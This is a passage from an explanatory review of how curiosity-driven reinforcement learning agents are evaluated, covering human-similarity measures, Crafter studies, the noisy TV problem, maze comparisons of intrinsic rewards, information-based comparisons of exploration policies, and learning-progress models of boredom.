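| What the formula uses | Correlation with human similarity |
|---|---|
| Raw counts | −0.36 |
| Whether each transition ever occurred | 0.79 |
| Logarithm of counts | 0.84 |
| Square root of counts | 0.84 |

The conclusion reverses with raw counts, the usual choice for a Dirichlet belief, so the finding applies only to versions that discount repetition. The researchers had a reason for dropping the raw-count version, and the version they chose doesn't have the highest correlation, so there is little sign that they picked it to get a good result.

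### Overlap with people depends on breadth

Human similarity and entropy are also linked by how they are defined. Suppose some people have seen 1,000 different images in a game, and similarity is the number of images both they and the agent saw divided by the number that either saw. An agent that sees only 100 images, all of which the people also saw, scores 100/1,000 = 0.10. A second agent that sees 1,000 images, 500 of which the people also saw, scores 500/1,500 = 0.33. The second agent scores higher because it saw more, even though only half of its images match the people's, compared with all of the first agent's. Up to a point, then, an agent raises both its entropy and its similarity by exploring more widely.

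Beyond that point the effect reverses. A third agent that sees 100,000 images, including all 1,000 that people found, has a similarity of only 0.01 because the extra images lower its score.

This matters in practice because the human recordings are short. An Atari agent played 400 times as many frames as the people did. The highest similarity any agent reached was 3.5% in Breakout, 1.2% in Montezuma's Revenge, 0.4% in Seaquest and 0.004% in Minecraft. The correlations therefore depend on small differences in a very small overlap between agents and people.

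The researchers also measured similarity using a metric based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each image occurs as well as whether it occurs. With this measure, entropy's correlation with human similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.77 and information gain's from 0.79 to 0.67, while empowerment's stayed at 0.66. Much of entropy's lead over empowerment therefore depended on the choice of similarity measure. The correlation between the game's score and human similarity fell the most, from 0.67 to 0.26.

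Matusch and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what instructions the human players had, so it is also unclear what the players were trying to do. If they were trying to score points, the measure reflects resemblance to people working on a task rather than to people exploring.

### Crafter and its achievements

Lidayan and colleagues avoided this last problem by collecting their own data from people who had no stated goal. They used Crafter, which Hafner designed to test agents both with and without external rewards (*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, 2021).

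A Crafter player moves around a map of 64 by 64 squares and sees only the small part nearby. The map has grassland, lakes, mountains and caves, and it is different in every game, so memorising a route doesn't help. The player must eat, drink and sleep, and there are more zombies at night. When the player's health runs out, the game ends and the next one starts with an empty inventory.

The game records 22 achievements, such as drinking water, defeating a zombie or making a stone sword, and some require a long chain of others. To collect a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, which the player makes at a table.

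Hafner combines the achievements into one score:

score = exp( (1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

where sᵢ is the percentage of games in which the agent unlocked achievement i. The logarithm gives rare successes more weight. Going from 0% to 1% on diamonds adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the sum, while going from 90% to 95% on wood adds only 0.05. This suits an agent without external reward, which may do something a few times, lose interest and move on.

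The table shows some of the results from 2021. RND and Plan2Explore, which seeks information gain, trained for a million steps without external reward. The human experts were five people who had read the instructions and practised for several hours.

| Percentage of games | Random actions | RND | Plan2Explore | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 100 |
| Place a table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 100 |
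| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 100 |
| Collect iron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Place a plant | 44.6 | 21.4 | 14.0 | 24 |
| Wake up after sleeping | 93.6 | 7.8 | 47.8 | 73 |
| Score | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 50.5 |

Here too, the ranking depends on how achievements are added up. RND earned 0.7 per game late in training on the game's own reward, which gives a point for each achievement and adjusts for health, while random actions earned 2.1. But RND has the higher score, because it sometimes got several steps into the tree and the random agent almost never did.

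### People with nothing in particular to do

Lidayan and colleagues recruited 51 children at a museum and 24 adults on a university campus. They made Crafter a little easier by lengthening the days and removing five of the most advanced actions. It was still too hard for the youngest children, so the analysis covers 26 children aged 8 to 12 and the adults. None had seen the game before, though most had played video games and many knew Minecraft. They watched a short video about the controller and could then play for up to 20 minutes, with no goal and no visible score. The children took over 1,300 actions on average and the adults over 2,700.

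Three kinds of agent trained for a million steps each, with 13 runs per kind. APT received a reward for state entropy, NovelD received one for reaching the border between familiar and unfamiliar states, and the third agent received an external reward for achievements. A random agent served as a baseline.

Five scores describe how far each player got:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mean achievement | Average share of the achievements reached in a single game |
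| Map coverage | Average share of the map visited in a single game |
| Overall achievement | Share of the achievements reached at least once in any game |
| Breadth | How much of the achievement tree the player filled in, level by level, up to the first incomplete level |
| Depth | The furthest level reached |

Adults scored higher than the children on every measure except breadth, and higher than both intrinsically trained agents on all five. NovelD did about as well as the children except on map coverage, where the children scored higher. The comparison is uneven because the agents had hundreds of times more experience of the game, while the people had a lifetime of experience outside it. That experience gives a person who sees an axe and a tree in the game a fair idea of what to try.

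### Which measures rose with human progress

Lidayan and colleagues computed entropy, information gain and empowerment for every player, but changed two of the formulas. They based information gain on ln(1 + N), where N is the number of times the player has taken a given action in a given state. They summed the increases in ln(1 + N) over each game, divided by the number of actions in it, and averaged over games. They estimated potential empowerment for each state from the player's own experience, then summed it over all states. If a player had never tried an action in some state, the researchers assumed that any outcome was possible, which kept that state's empowerment low.

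The finding on information gain has changed between versions of the study, which began as a workshop poster, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* by Du, Kosoy and colleagues. In the 2025 preprint, Lidayan and colleagues found that people's achievement scores rose with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain. In the November 2026 version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they report this pattern only for children. Among adults, all three measures rose with progress. The participants and formulas are the same in both versions, so the adult result for information gain is probably close to the threshold for significance.

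The links with entropy and empowerment result partly from how the measures are defined, much as in the Atari study. The state abstraction includes the player's inventory but not movement. Making a pickaxe is an achievement, and it also adds an item to the inventory, which creates a new state and tends to raise entropy. Empowerment rises when the player has wood and stands beside a table, because more actions then have an effect. It would therefore be hard for a player to collect many achievements without raising both measures.

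Length of play may matter too. Someone who plays for longer has more chances to reach achievements, can spread over more states and has more states to add up in the empowerment total. Information gain is an average per action, so playing longer doesn't raise it in the same way. Many of the children stopped early, including some who were making rapid progress. Differences in length of play alone could produce some of the pattern in the children's data, although they can't explain a link with the mean achievement score, which is an average per game.

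In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. People's information gain per game fell as they used up the easy discoveries, but it stayed higher than that of any agent. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy could guide an agent early on, when there are many new states to see, and empowerment later, when the agent still has to learn how to control them.

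The suggestion is plausible, but the curves are weaker evidence for it than they look, because almost anyone who keeps playing would produce these shapes, whatever motivates them. Total empowerment grows whenever a player tries an untested action and finds it has a definite result, so it can keep rising while untested actions remain. Average information gain has to fall as counts build up, because each repetition adds less to a logarithm.

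A more direct test is to train an agent to maximize empowerment and measure its progress. Lidayan and colleagues left this out because it required too much computation. Ji and colleagues have since done it with two policies. One learns a set of distinguishable skills, and they estimate a state's empowerment by the number of skills that work from it. The other learns to reach states with high estimated empowerment.

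In a fast version of Crafter, their agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per game after a billion steps, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without external reward. Early in training, it also walled itself in with plants and tables when enemies came at night. Hafner's human experts earned 14.3 points per game, where a point is roughly one achievement.

An agent that seeks control ends up doing many of the things that people do in Crafter. However, Ji and colleagues measured empowerment over the inventory alone, so that an agent making itself hungry wouldn't count as control. Most achievements involve the inventory, so this choice steers the agent towards them. Ji and colleagues also warn that high empowerment doesn't guarantee meaningful behaviour, which is why they counted achievements separately.

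### Why the two studies disagree on information gain

Information gain had a correlation of 0.79 with human similarity in the Atari and Minecraft data, but no clear link with children's progress in Crafter. The two studies calculated it differently. Lidayan and colleagues chose the logarithm of counts because it had worked well for Matusch and colleagues, but also divided by the number of actions. This division would have changed nothing in the earlier study, because every agent played the same number of frames of a given game. People in Crafter played for different lengths of time, so the division can reverse a ranking.

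Suppose a child takes 50 actions in one game, each a different combination of state and action. Each action adds ln 2 = 0.69, so the child's total is 35 and the average per action is 0.69. An adult takes 500 actions in one game, covering 100 combinations five times each, for a total of 100 × ln 6 = 179 and an average of 0.36. The adult has tried twice as many combinations and has about five times the total, but the child's average is nearly twice as high.

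The games also differ in how often actions have an effect. Most actions in an Atari game move something on the screen, while most actions in Crafter do nothing in most states. For example, pressing the button for a wooden sword does nothing if the player has no wood. The formula still gives credit for each new combination of state and action. Lidayan and colleagues think this explains the children's result. Children tried as many things as adults, but had a poorer sense of what was likely to work, so more of their attempts had no effect.

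Finally, the studies correlate different things. Matusch and colleagues compared very different agents, including an idle one and a trained explorer, and measured how much the images each agent saw overlapped with those people saw. Lidayan and colleagues compared people with each other and measured how far each person got. A measure can distinguish idle agents from active ones but fail to distinguish one curious child from another. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows whether information gain motivates people.

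### Are people a suitable standard?

People are an attractive reference because they explore well without a score. In Crafter, adults got further in 20 minutes than agents trained on intrinsic rewards did in a million steps. Using human data also removes one source of circularity, because the data don't come from any agent's training objective.

But people explore in different ways. Giron and Wu (2023), in *Do humans and algorithms learn alike?*, describe children's behaviour as more random and adults' as more goal-directed, so a change that makes an agent explore more like children could make it explore less like adults. Experience matters too. The experts in Hafner's study had instructions and hours of practice, while the players in the study by Lidayan and colleagues had neither, so the two groups' logs would probably look quite different.

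People also have weaknesses not worth copying. Adults find it harder to work out a rule when an effect needs several causes at once than when any one cause is enough. Precup (2026) reports in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* that adults do much better on rules with several required causes when they can run their own tests, but still need more tests than for the other kind. Some language models were nearly as accurate as people and had a similar gap between the two kinds of rule, but often explored less efficiently. People can also persist with outcomes that are purely random.

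People also leave parts of a game untried. Hafner's experts placed a plant in 24% of their games, while the random agent did so in 45%, presumably because the experts had more useful things to do. An evaluator interested in purpose would favor the experts, but one measuring only how much of the game a player has touched would have to credit the random agent for the plants.

Some of what makes people good explorers may not show up in these measures. Lidayan and colleagues transcribed what players said to themselves and had a language model mark the remarks that expressed a goal, such as wanting to get the tree. Among the children, the share of such remarks correlated with the mean achievement score at 0.80, while the share of questions did not correlate significantly with any score. The sample was only ten children, and those doing well may simply have had more goals to talk about. Still,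 entropy, information gain and empowerment are computed from states and actions, so two players with identical logs would get identical values even if only one had a plan.

Whether human data helps measure breadth depends on how an evaluator uses it. Matusch and colleagues scored agents by how closely their behaviour matched people's, so an agent that discovers something no person has seen scores lower for it. That is reasonable if the goal is a human-like player, but it is a poor way to measure breadth. Lidayan and colleagues scored people and agents on the same list of achievements. The list still reflects what a game designer thought worth doing, but an agent could in principle outscore every person on it.

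## Does a high intrinsic reward show that an agent has explored well?

An agent can earn a high intrinsic reward without learning anything. The standard example is the noisy TV problem, in which a maze contains a television that switches to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button. If the agent's reward is prediction error, every press earns a reward because the next channel is unpredictable. The agent may then watch television forever and leave the rest of the maze unexplored.

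Burda, Edwards and colleagues built this maze for *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). It had nine rooms, and the agent received an intrinsic reward for prediction error and an external reward of 1 for reaching the last room. Without the television, such agents typically learned to reach the last room every time, while agents with only the external reward never found it. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents reached the last room consistently after long training.

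Prediction error is still a useful reward in many environments. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on it alone in 48 Atari games, and their better version scored more game points than random play in 75% of them. They saw no agent get trapped by randomness in these games, so they had to build the maze.

### Which rewards fade in front of the television

Suppose the television has eight equally likely channels. A common measure of surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent's model gave the outcome. Once the model has learned the odds perfectly, p is 1/8 for every channel, so every press earns a reward of 3 bits indefinitely. A corridor where every step has a known result gives no reward. In general, the long-run reward for an action is the entropy of its outcome, so the agent ends up at the most random thing it can find. Burda and colleagues add that a model too simple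 for its environment causes the same problem, because anything it can't predict looks random.

One attempted remedy makes the agent ignore what it can't affect, by predicting only the screen features that help to identify its last action. This works for a television that flickers by itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts how it fails when the agent holds the remote control, because the picture then depends on the agent's action. That failure led to RND, the novelty method from the earlier sections. An RND agent learns to reproduce the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network for the current screen, instead of predicting what comes next, and its error shrinks as the screen becomes familiar.

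Whether a novelty reward fades depends on how many pictures the television can show. With eight channels, the agent has soon seen each picture many times and the reward shrinks, but it never falls if every picture is new. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) makes the same distinction between a television with a few preset images and one with an endless supply, which could trap an agent permanently. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested the endless kind in a 3D maze where the agent carried the television and could switch to a new image of white noise at any time. Both RND and the paper's improved version of it gave their highest rewards for watching the television.

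Information gain fades as the agent learns. After 1,000 presses, one more can change the agent's estimate of any channel's probability by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. Until the gain fades, however, noise can keep attracting the agent. In the grid world of Mantiuk and colleagues, a snapshot of the information-gain reward still showed high values on the slippery ice, which is why the agent kept sliding into the lava.

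Empowerment is zero for a random television because no button press has a predictable effect. But a remote control with one button for each of eight channels gives an agent 3 bits of empowerment for as long as the agent holds it, even after there is nothing left to learn.

| Intrinsic reward | Eight random channels | Endless new pictures | Eight channels the agent can select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Stays high | Stays high | Fades |
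| Novelty | Fades | Stays high | Fades |
| Information gain | Fades | Fades if the model can learn that the pictures are noise | Fades |
| Empowerment | Zero | Zero | Stays high |

A further remedy, related to rewarding learning progress, is to subtract the part of the error that will never go away. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, train a second network to estimate this part:

reward = current prediction error − estimated error after learning

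For the random television, both terms settle at the same value and the reward goes to zero. The second network only has to learn how hard something is to predict, which is easier than predicting it, so its estimate becomes useful early. In a small grid world that mixed learnable and random transitions, agents trained this way learned a more accurate model, and learned it faster, than agents rewarded using raw prediction error, visit counts or RND. However, the estimate also includes error from anything this particular model cannot learn. A pattern that is too hard for the model therefore earns the agent as little reward as noise does, and the agent will ignore it.

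The television can also mislead evaluators if they count every distinct picture as a new state. They can avoid this by treating all the pictures as one state, but only if they already know the pictures are noise.

### People also kept returning to a random region

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, asked whether people get stuck in the same way. Their participants saw one image at a time and clicked one of three disks below it to move to another image. A chain of six images led to a goal, and wrong clicks sent the participant to one of two trap images. At the fourth image, one disk led into a region of 50 more images that contained no goal. There, two of the three disks led to another of the 50 at random, while the third always led back to the chain.

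The participants had to find a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers had made two of them practically unreachable. Each participant therefore kept finding the same goal, and its value was random. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal.

During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps but spent more time in the random region in the second half than in the first. In later searches, the less their goal was worth, the more time they spent there. This is partly sensible, since someone who has found 2 francs knows that there is more to find. But the 2-franc group's searches didn't get shorter from the second round to the fifth, and some people in the 4-franc group kept exploring the region even though there was nothing better left to find. Being lost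 doesn't fully explain this, because when the researchers asked for a map at the end, 30 of the 57 people drew the whole path from the traps to the last image before the goal.

The researchers then fitted four models to the clicks. Three combined the money with an intrinsic reward (novelty, surprise or information gain), and the fourth had no intrinsic reward. The novelty model best predicted the clicks of most participants, with information gain second. The novelty model predicted over 40% of the clicks in the first search and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

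The number of images in the random region helps explain why a novelty model would fit. The region held 50 of the 58 non-goal images, so an agent that spread its time evenly over all 58 would spend 86% of it there. With five random images instead of 50, a novelty-seeking agent would have had much less reason to stay. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the region to changing channels or scrolling through social media, where there is always something different to see, rather than to staring at a grey flicker. They warn that the result may not hold for exploration without external reward, because their participants were searching for money. They also warn that a model with 27 adjustable parameters may summarise behaviour well without describing how people think.

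This complicates using people as the standard, because an agent that spends half its time on random images could score well for resembling people and still learn very little.

### Six rewards, three aims and 135 kinds of maze

Noise is only one feature of an environment. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) varied several features to see how well each intrinsic reward served different purposes.

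The program builds an environment by generating a branching maze of single states, turning some of these states into grid-like rooms, and then giving each room a type. A sink room has many extra one-way entrances, so an agent keeps ending up there. A source room has many extra one-way exits to distant places. In a stochastic room, actions sometimes lead to a random neighbouring state. A neutral room has none of these features. The main environments had 100 states, 64 of them in four rooms.

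The simulated agents started with no information about the maze, stored everything they observed and planned with the model they had built so far. The six rewards were novelty, surprise, information gain, empowerment, the maximum occupancy principle (MOP) and successor-predecessor intrinsic exploration (SPIE). MOP rewards varied actions as well as unlikely outcomes, and SPIE rewards reaching states that are hard to get to from elsewhere.

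The researchers judged the agents on three measures: the share of states still unvisited, the error in the agent's estimated transition probabilities, and how far its visits were from a perfectly even spread. They ran each agent for 2,000 steps in 50 mazes of each class. The agents' ranking changed from one class of maze to another.

| Class of maze | What happened |
|---|---|
| Neutral rooms only | Novelty, surprise and information gain discovered states about equally fast |
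| One sink room | Novelty discovered states fastest, because the surprise and information-gain agents tried every action and kept landing in the sink |
| One source room | Surprise and information gain produced better models, because novelty agents avoided returning to the source room often enough to learn its many exits |
| One stochastic room | Surprise and MOP agents stayed in the random room, so their visits were very uneven |
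| One room of each kind | Surprise and information gain had an advantage in learning the large number of actions |

The shape of the maze mattered as much as its rooms. In mazes with a sink, the researchers varied the layout from a straight line of states to a tree with many branches. Novelty and SPIE were among the best rewards on the line and among the worst on the tree, both for discovering states and for learning the model. A novelty agent may miss side branches because it returns to a rarely visited state it knows about instead of trying a new action. Gruaz and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment that found novelty to be the main driver of human exploration used an environment much like the straight line.

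They then ran the comparison on 135 classes of maze, with 100 mazes in each. On average, information gain did best at discovering states and learning the model, while novelty did best at spreading visits evenly. Empowerment did badly throughout because the agent had to estimate it from its own incomplete model. In that model, an untried action could lead anywhere, so unknown places seemed to offer no control and the agent stayed where it was.

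Next, the researchers combined the two best rewards:

reward = α × information gain + (1 − α) × novelty

With α at 0.5 or 0.75, the agent almost always did about as well as the best single-reward agent on all three aims, and occasionally did better. The largest improvement over pure information gain was in the evenness of visits, where adding any share of novelty brought the agent close to the best score.

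The three aims correspond to practical needs. In a further test, the researchers hid a prize in the maze. Information gain did best when the prize was there from the start, and when it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent was told where. Novelty did best when the prize appeared late and unannounced, since an agent that keeps visiting every state will soon find anything new. The mixture with α at 0.75 was close to the best in all three cases.

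However, these results partly follow from the choice of aims. An agent that maximises this novelty reward over the long run spreads its visits evenly, and information gain measures how much the agent's model changes. The researchers acknowledge both links but argue that agents with incomplete knowledge and a limited horizon needn't behave like the ideal. They also tuned each agent's randomness separately for every combination of reward, aim and class of maze. An agent that has to serve several aims at once with one setting and an imperfect memory may do worse.

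The choice of evenness measure can also change which agent ranks higher. Gruaz and colleagues score agents by the root-mean-square distance from an even spread, but they justify this measure by return times. An agent that spends a share p of its steps in a state comes back to it every 1/p steps on average, and the mean return time over all states is shortest when visits are even. In the ten-room building from the section on counting visits, agent A spent 91% of its steps in one room and 1% in each of the others, while agent B divided its time evenly among five rooms and never entered the rest. If they continued like this, A's mean return time would be 90 steps and B's would be infinite, so A would rank higher, even though B has the smaller root-mean-square distance (0.10, compared with 0.27 for A). The results were similar when the researchers replaced the root-mean-square distance with a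 Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the choice probably made little difference in their mazes.

Intrinsic rewards that are strongly correlated in the same data can lead to very different exploration when an agent pursues them. The researchers let an agent move at random through the mixed mazes and computed all six rewards at every step. While the agent was still learning, surprise, information gain and MOP had correlations of at least 0.87 with each other, since all three are high for untried actions and low for familiar, reliable ones. Yet an agent that seeks surprise eventually settles in the stochastic room, while one that seeks information gain explores widely and then drifts towards random behaviour once it has nothing left to learn.

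### Comparing agents by what their records could replace

Each of the three aims describes one thing that good exploration might achieve. Viteri and colleagues start from the more general idea that one policy explores at least as well as another if the first policy's record can be used to reproduce what the second would have seen.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the agent switches the machine on, it must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection mode immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but leaves the display off. Play mode keeps the display on, but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. Whenever the display responds, it shows a digit set by the agent's button and a colour set by a coin flip. The agent knows this rule from the start, so it has nothing to learn from the display. It can hear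 the alarm in either mode.

An agent that inspects can produce a fake record of play with exactly the same probabilities as a real one. It copies its own record of the alarm, chooses buttons as the playing agent would, and flips coins for the colours. An agent that plays can't fake a record of inspection this way, because if the alarm hasn't rung yet, it can't tell whether the alarm will ring later or never, and has to guess what inspection would have revealed.

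The formal version uses a decoder, a fixed procedure that turns one record into another and may use randomness. Its only input is a record, so the same decoder has to work in every possible world (here, the worlds differ in whether and when the alarm rings). Its error in each world is the total variation distance between the real and reproduced records, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under their two distributions. The deficiency is the best decoder's largest error across these worlds. One policy explores at least as well as another if, for every finite record of the second, the deficiency can be made as small as one likes by running the first for long enough.

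Suppose that an agent inspects with probability s, and that we want to reproduce the answer inspection gives. Compare a world where the alarm never rings with one where it rings after the agent's record ends. If the agent inspected, the record contains the answer. If it didn't, the record looks the same in both worlds, so the decoder must answer "it will ring" with the same probability q in both. It is wrong with probability (1 − s)q in the first world and (1 − s)(1 − q) in the second. The larger of the two is smallest when q is 1/2, which gives

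deficiency = (1 − s)/2

An agent that always inspects has a deficiency of 0, one that inspects 80% of the time has 0.1, and one that never inspects has 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin. A longer record doesn't help, because for any length of record, there is a possible world where the alarm rings after it ends.

### Why the display earns more than the answer

Three common rewards pay more for play, even though inspection provides strictly more evidence.

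With a count-based reward, inspection yields little reward because nearly every later observation is the same, with the display off and the alarm silent. In a run of 1,000 steps, an agent that inspects earns at most about 64 under the formula that Viteri and colleagues use. An agent that chooses play and keeps pressing one button sees two further kinds of observation, one for each colour, and earns about 104. The researchers prove that in any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this reward skips inspection.

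With a surprise reward, an agent receives one bit for each coin flip on the display and nothing for a blank display. It also receives more reward if it doesn't know about the alarm. Under the example's probabilities, the first chance for the alarm to ring gives an expected surprise of 0.81 bits to an agent that skipped inspection and 0.50 bits to one that inspected. The policies that earn the most reward therefore skip inspection, whatever the discount factor.

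With an empowerment reward, the agent receives one bit whenever the working display responds, because the agent's button determines the digit. Over a long run, a policy that inspects with probability s receives an average of (1 − s)/2 bits per step. This equals the policy's deficiency, so on this machine, policies that receive more empowerment reward provide less information about the alarm.

The visit counts from the earlier section would also mislead an evaluator here. If we treat each kind of observation as a state, the playing agent's record has an effective number of about 2.8 states, and the inspecting agent's has barely more than 1. An evaluator who saw only the counts would pick the playing agent because its experience was more varied, even though the inspecting agent has more evidence about the world.

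A separate example with three states shows that an agent can maximize state entropy without exploring well. From the starting state, a "test" action leads to the left or right room depending on hidden wiring, and a "random" action leads to either room with equal probability. The agent then stays in that room. Over many runs with the same wiring, the test action always leads to the same room and the random action leads to both equally often, so the random action has the higher state entropy. Only the test action reveals the wiring, but the policy with the highest entropy never uses it and has a deficiency of 0.5. Similar examples give deficiencies of 1/3 for the best MOP policy and between 1/4 and 1/2 for the best DIAYN policies.

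### Rewards for changing one's mind

Information gain is a better indicator of exploration because it rewards the agent only when its beliefs about the world change, but the formula still matters. Viteri and colleagues compare four ways to score a change of belief in a world that hides four random bits. The agent can either see all four at once or see three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth.

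| Reward for a change of belief | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (sum of squared changes in probability) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger (squared changes in the square roots) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute (sum of absolute changes) | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The last two rewards can be higher for an agent that learns less. They add up how far the agent's beliefs move at each step, and several short moves can total more than one long move. The expected totals for information gain and Brier depend only on where the beliefs start and end, so splitting the evidence into stages doesn't raise them.

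The researchers prove that if one policy explores strictly better than another by their definition, it also has a higher total information gain and a higher total Brier reward, without discounting. The proof requires a finite number of possible worlds, actions and observations, and the agent must initially give every world some probability. The result extends to certain infinite sets of worlds, but not to the alarm machine, because its delay can be arbitrarily long. For that machine, the total information gain is 2 bits in either mode. An agent that plays eventually hears the alarm if it rings at all, and after a long silence it becomes almost certain that the alarm never will. If the agent discounts future rewards, even slightly, inspection again has the higher total because it provides the evidence sooner.

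For any set of worlds, Viteri and colleagues construct a score. They make an infinite list of things an agent could have tried, measure how badly a policy's record reproduces each one, and subtract a weighted sum of these errors from 1. This score rises with every strict improvement, but no program can calculate it for every policy. For example, a policy could wait while it runs a computer program in the background, and press a revealing button only if that program stops. Its score would be high if the program stops and low if it runs forever, so a program that could always calculate the score could also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

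### How far the comparison can be used

These proofs all concern policies that maximise their reward perfectly, and they don't show that training would produce such a policy. Training also usually involves many restarts, so an agent could try both modes of the alarm machine and have more evidence in its training log than its final policy would collect in one run.

The method also requires a list of possible worlds and the probabilities of everything that could happen in each. Such a list can be written for a toy machine, but nobody has one for Minecraft or the web. The closest practical measure in this section is Gruaz and colleagues' model accuracy, which also checks what the agent learned about actions it seldom took. But because it averages over all transitions, it may hardly change when the agent learns one decisive fact, such as whether an alarm will ever ring.

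Viteri and colleagues tried their idea on 22 small sets, each containing four or eight worlds, where a computer could find the best policies for each objective. They checked whether each policy's record after five observations could reproduce six reference records with an error of at most 0.02.

| What the policy maximised | Sets of worlds in which it reproduced all six records |
|---|---|
| Low worst-case reproduction error | 16 of 22 |
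| Low average reproduction error | 14 of 22 |
| Brier reward | 10 of 22 |
| Information gain | 8 of 22 |
| Count-based reward | 5 of 22 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 4 of 22 |

The count-based policies barely beat random actions. The lead of the first two rows is less impressive than it looks, because those policies were optimised for reproducing records and the researchers designed the comparison after looking at these cases. An earlier test on ten sets of worlds measured how well an agent could answer yes-or-no questions about its world. In that test, the researchers' objective never beat the Brier reward and lost to it five times.

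Often the comparison has no winner. Suppose a world hides two bits and the agent can read only one. If it reads the first with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2 for the first bit and s/2 for the second, so lowering one error raises the other. Something similar happened in the 22 sets of worlds, where the researchers paired policies that minimised average reproduction error with alternatives that earned at least as much Brier reward. In 21 of the 22 pairs, neither record could exactly reproduce the other. Each agent had found something the other had missed, so an evaluator would have to decide which discovery matters more to rank them.

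## How are boredom and task switching measured?

The measures in the earlier sections add up what an agent has gathered over a whole run, so they don't show when it lost interest in something or what it turned to next. Researchers study these changes either by computing a signal inside the agent that falls when an activity stops yielding anything new, or by recording from outside when the agent changes activity.

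Some psychologists hold that human boredom signals that a person's engagement has left a comfortable range and pushes the person to look for something better to do. *The Regulatory Character of Boredom in AI* (Schöfer, Danckert and colleagues, 2025) summarises this functional view.

### From prediction error to learning progress

Schmidhuber proposed an early form of the prediction-error reward in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). The reward falls as the model improves, so the agent gets "bored" with what is familiar and moves on to what it can't yet predict.

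In another paper from the same year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), he pointed out that an agent rewarded for prediction error never gets bored with randomness, which is the noisy TV problem. He therefore rewarded improvement in prediction instead. One network learned to predict the environment, a second learned to predict the size of the first one's errors, and the agent earned a reward when the expected error fell. He tested this in a world of 100 states where some reactions were random and others fixed. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where the model could still improve.

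Later papers call this kind of reward learning progress. In its simplest form it is

learning progress = earlier average error − recent average error

where both averages come from the same activity. Take an agent that can choose among three activities:

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Being learned | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

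An agent that seeks error picks the random activity and stays there, because the error never drops, while an agent that seeks progress picks the activity it is still learning. If the error in that activity goes from 0.30 to 0.23, 0.18, 0.15, 0.14 and 0.14, the progress at each step is 0.07, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0. The activity then offers no more progress than the other two, so the agent has no reason to stay.

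The agent may leave an activity earlier if a better one becomes available. If a fourth activity offered progress of 0.04, the agent would switch as soon as its current progress dropped to 0.03, even though it still had a little to learn. This kind of boredom depends on the alternatives as well as the activity itself, so the same agent can stay with an activity longer when it has fewer other things to do.

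Real measurements are also noisy. If each attempt either succeeds or fails, and the agent compares success rates across two successive blocks of 25 attempts, an activity with coin-flip outcomes will appear to improve by 0.10 or more about a quarter of the time. Longer blocks make these errors less common, but the agent takes longer to notice that it has stopped learning.

### Progress has to be measured within one activity

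An agent that ignores which activity its errors came from can earn reward for progress just by switching activities. If it goes from the random activity in the table to the mastered one, its error drops from 0.50 to 0.05, which looks like progress of 0.45, more than four times what it earned by learning. Switching back counts as an equal loss, but in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) expected such rewards to produce a robot that jumps between activities instead of concentrating on any of them.

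Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity compares prediction errors only between similar situations. The robot begins with one region that covers every combination of sensor readings and actions. Once a region has a set number of examples, the program splits it in two so that the examples in each part are as alike as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. To calculate a region's progress, the program typically averages its latest 25 or so errors and compares the result with the same average 15 errors earlier. The robot usually chooses the action whose region has shown the most progress. It sometimes acts at random, which lets it detect when another region has become more rewarding.

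The researchers first tried this on a simulated robot with two wheels, a loudspeaker and a toy that reacted to sound. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. One range of sounds made the toy move at random. Another made it jump to the robot, which kept the distance near zero. A third made it stand still, so the distance depended on the robot's wheel speeds.

For about 250 steps the robot made all kinds of sounds. It then concentrated on the ones that brought the toy to it, and later on the ones that stopped the toy. It rarely made the sounds with random effects. Over 100 runs, it learned how wheel speeds affect the distance about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random. At first, though, the random robot was ahead, because the curious one was spending its time on the easy sounds.

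### The playground experiment

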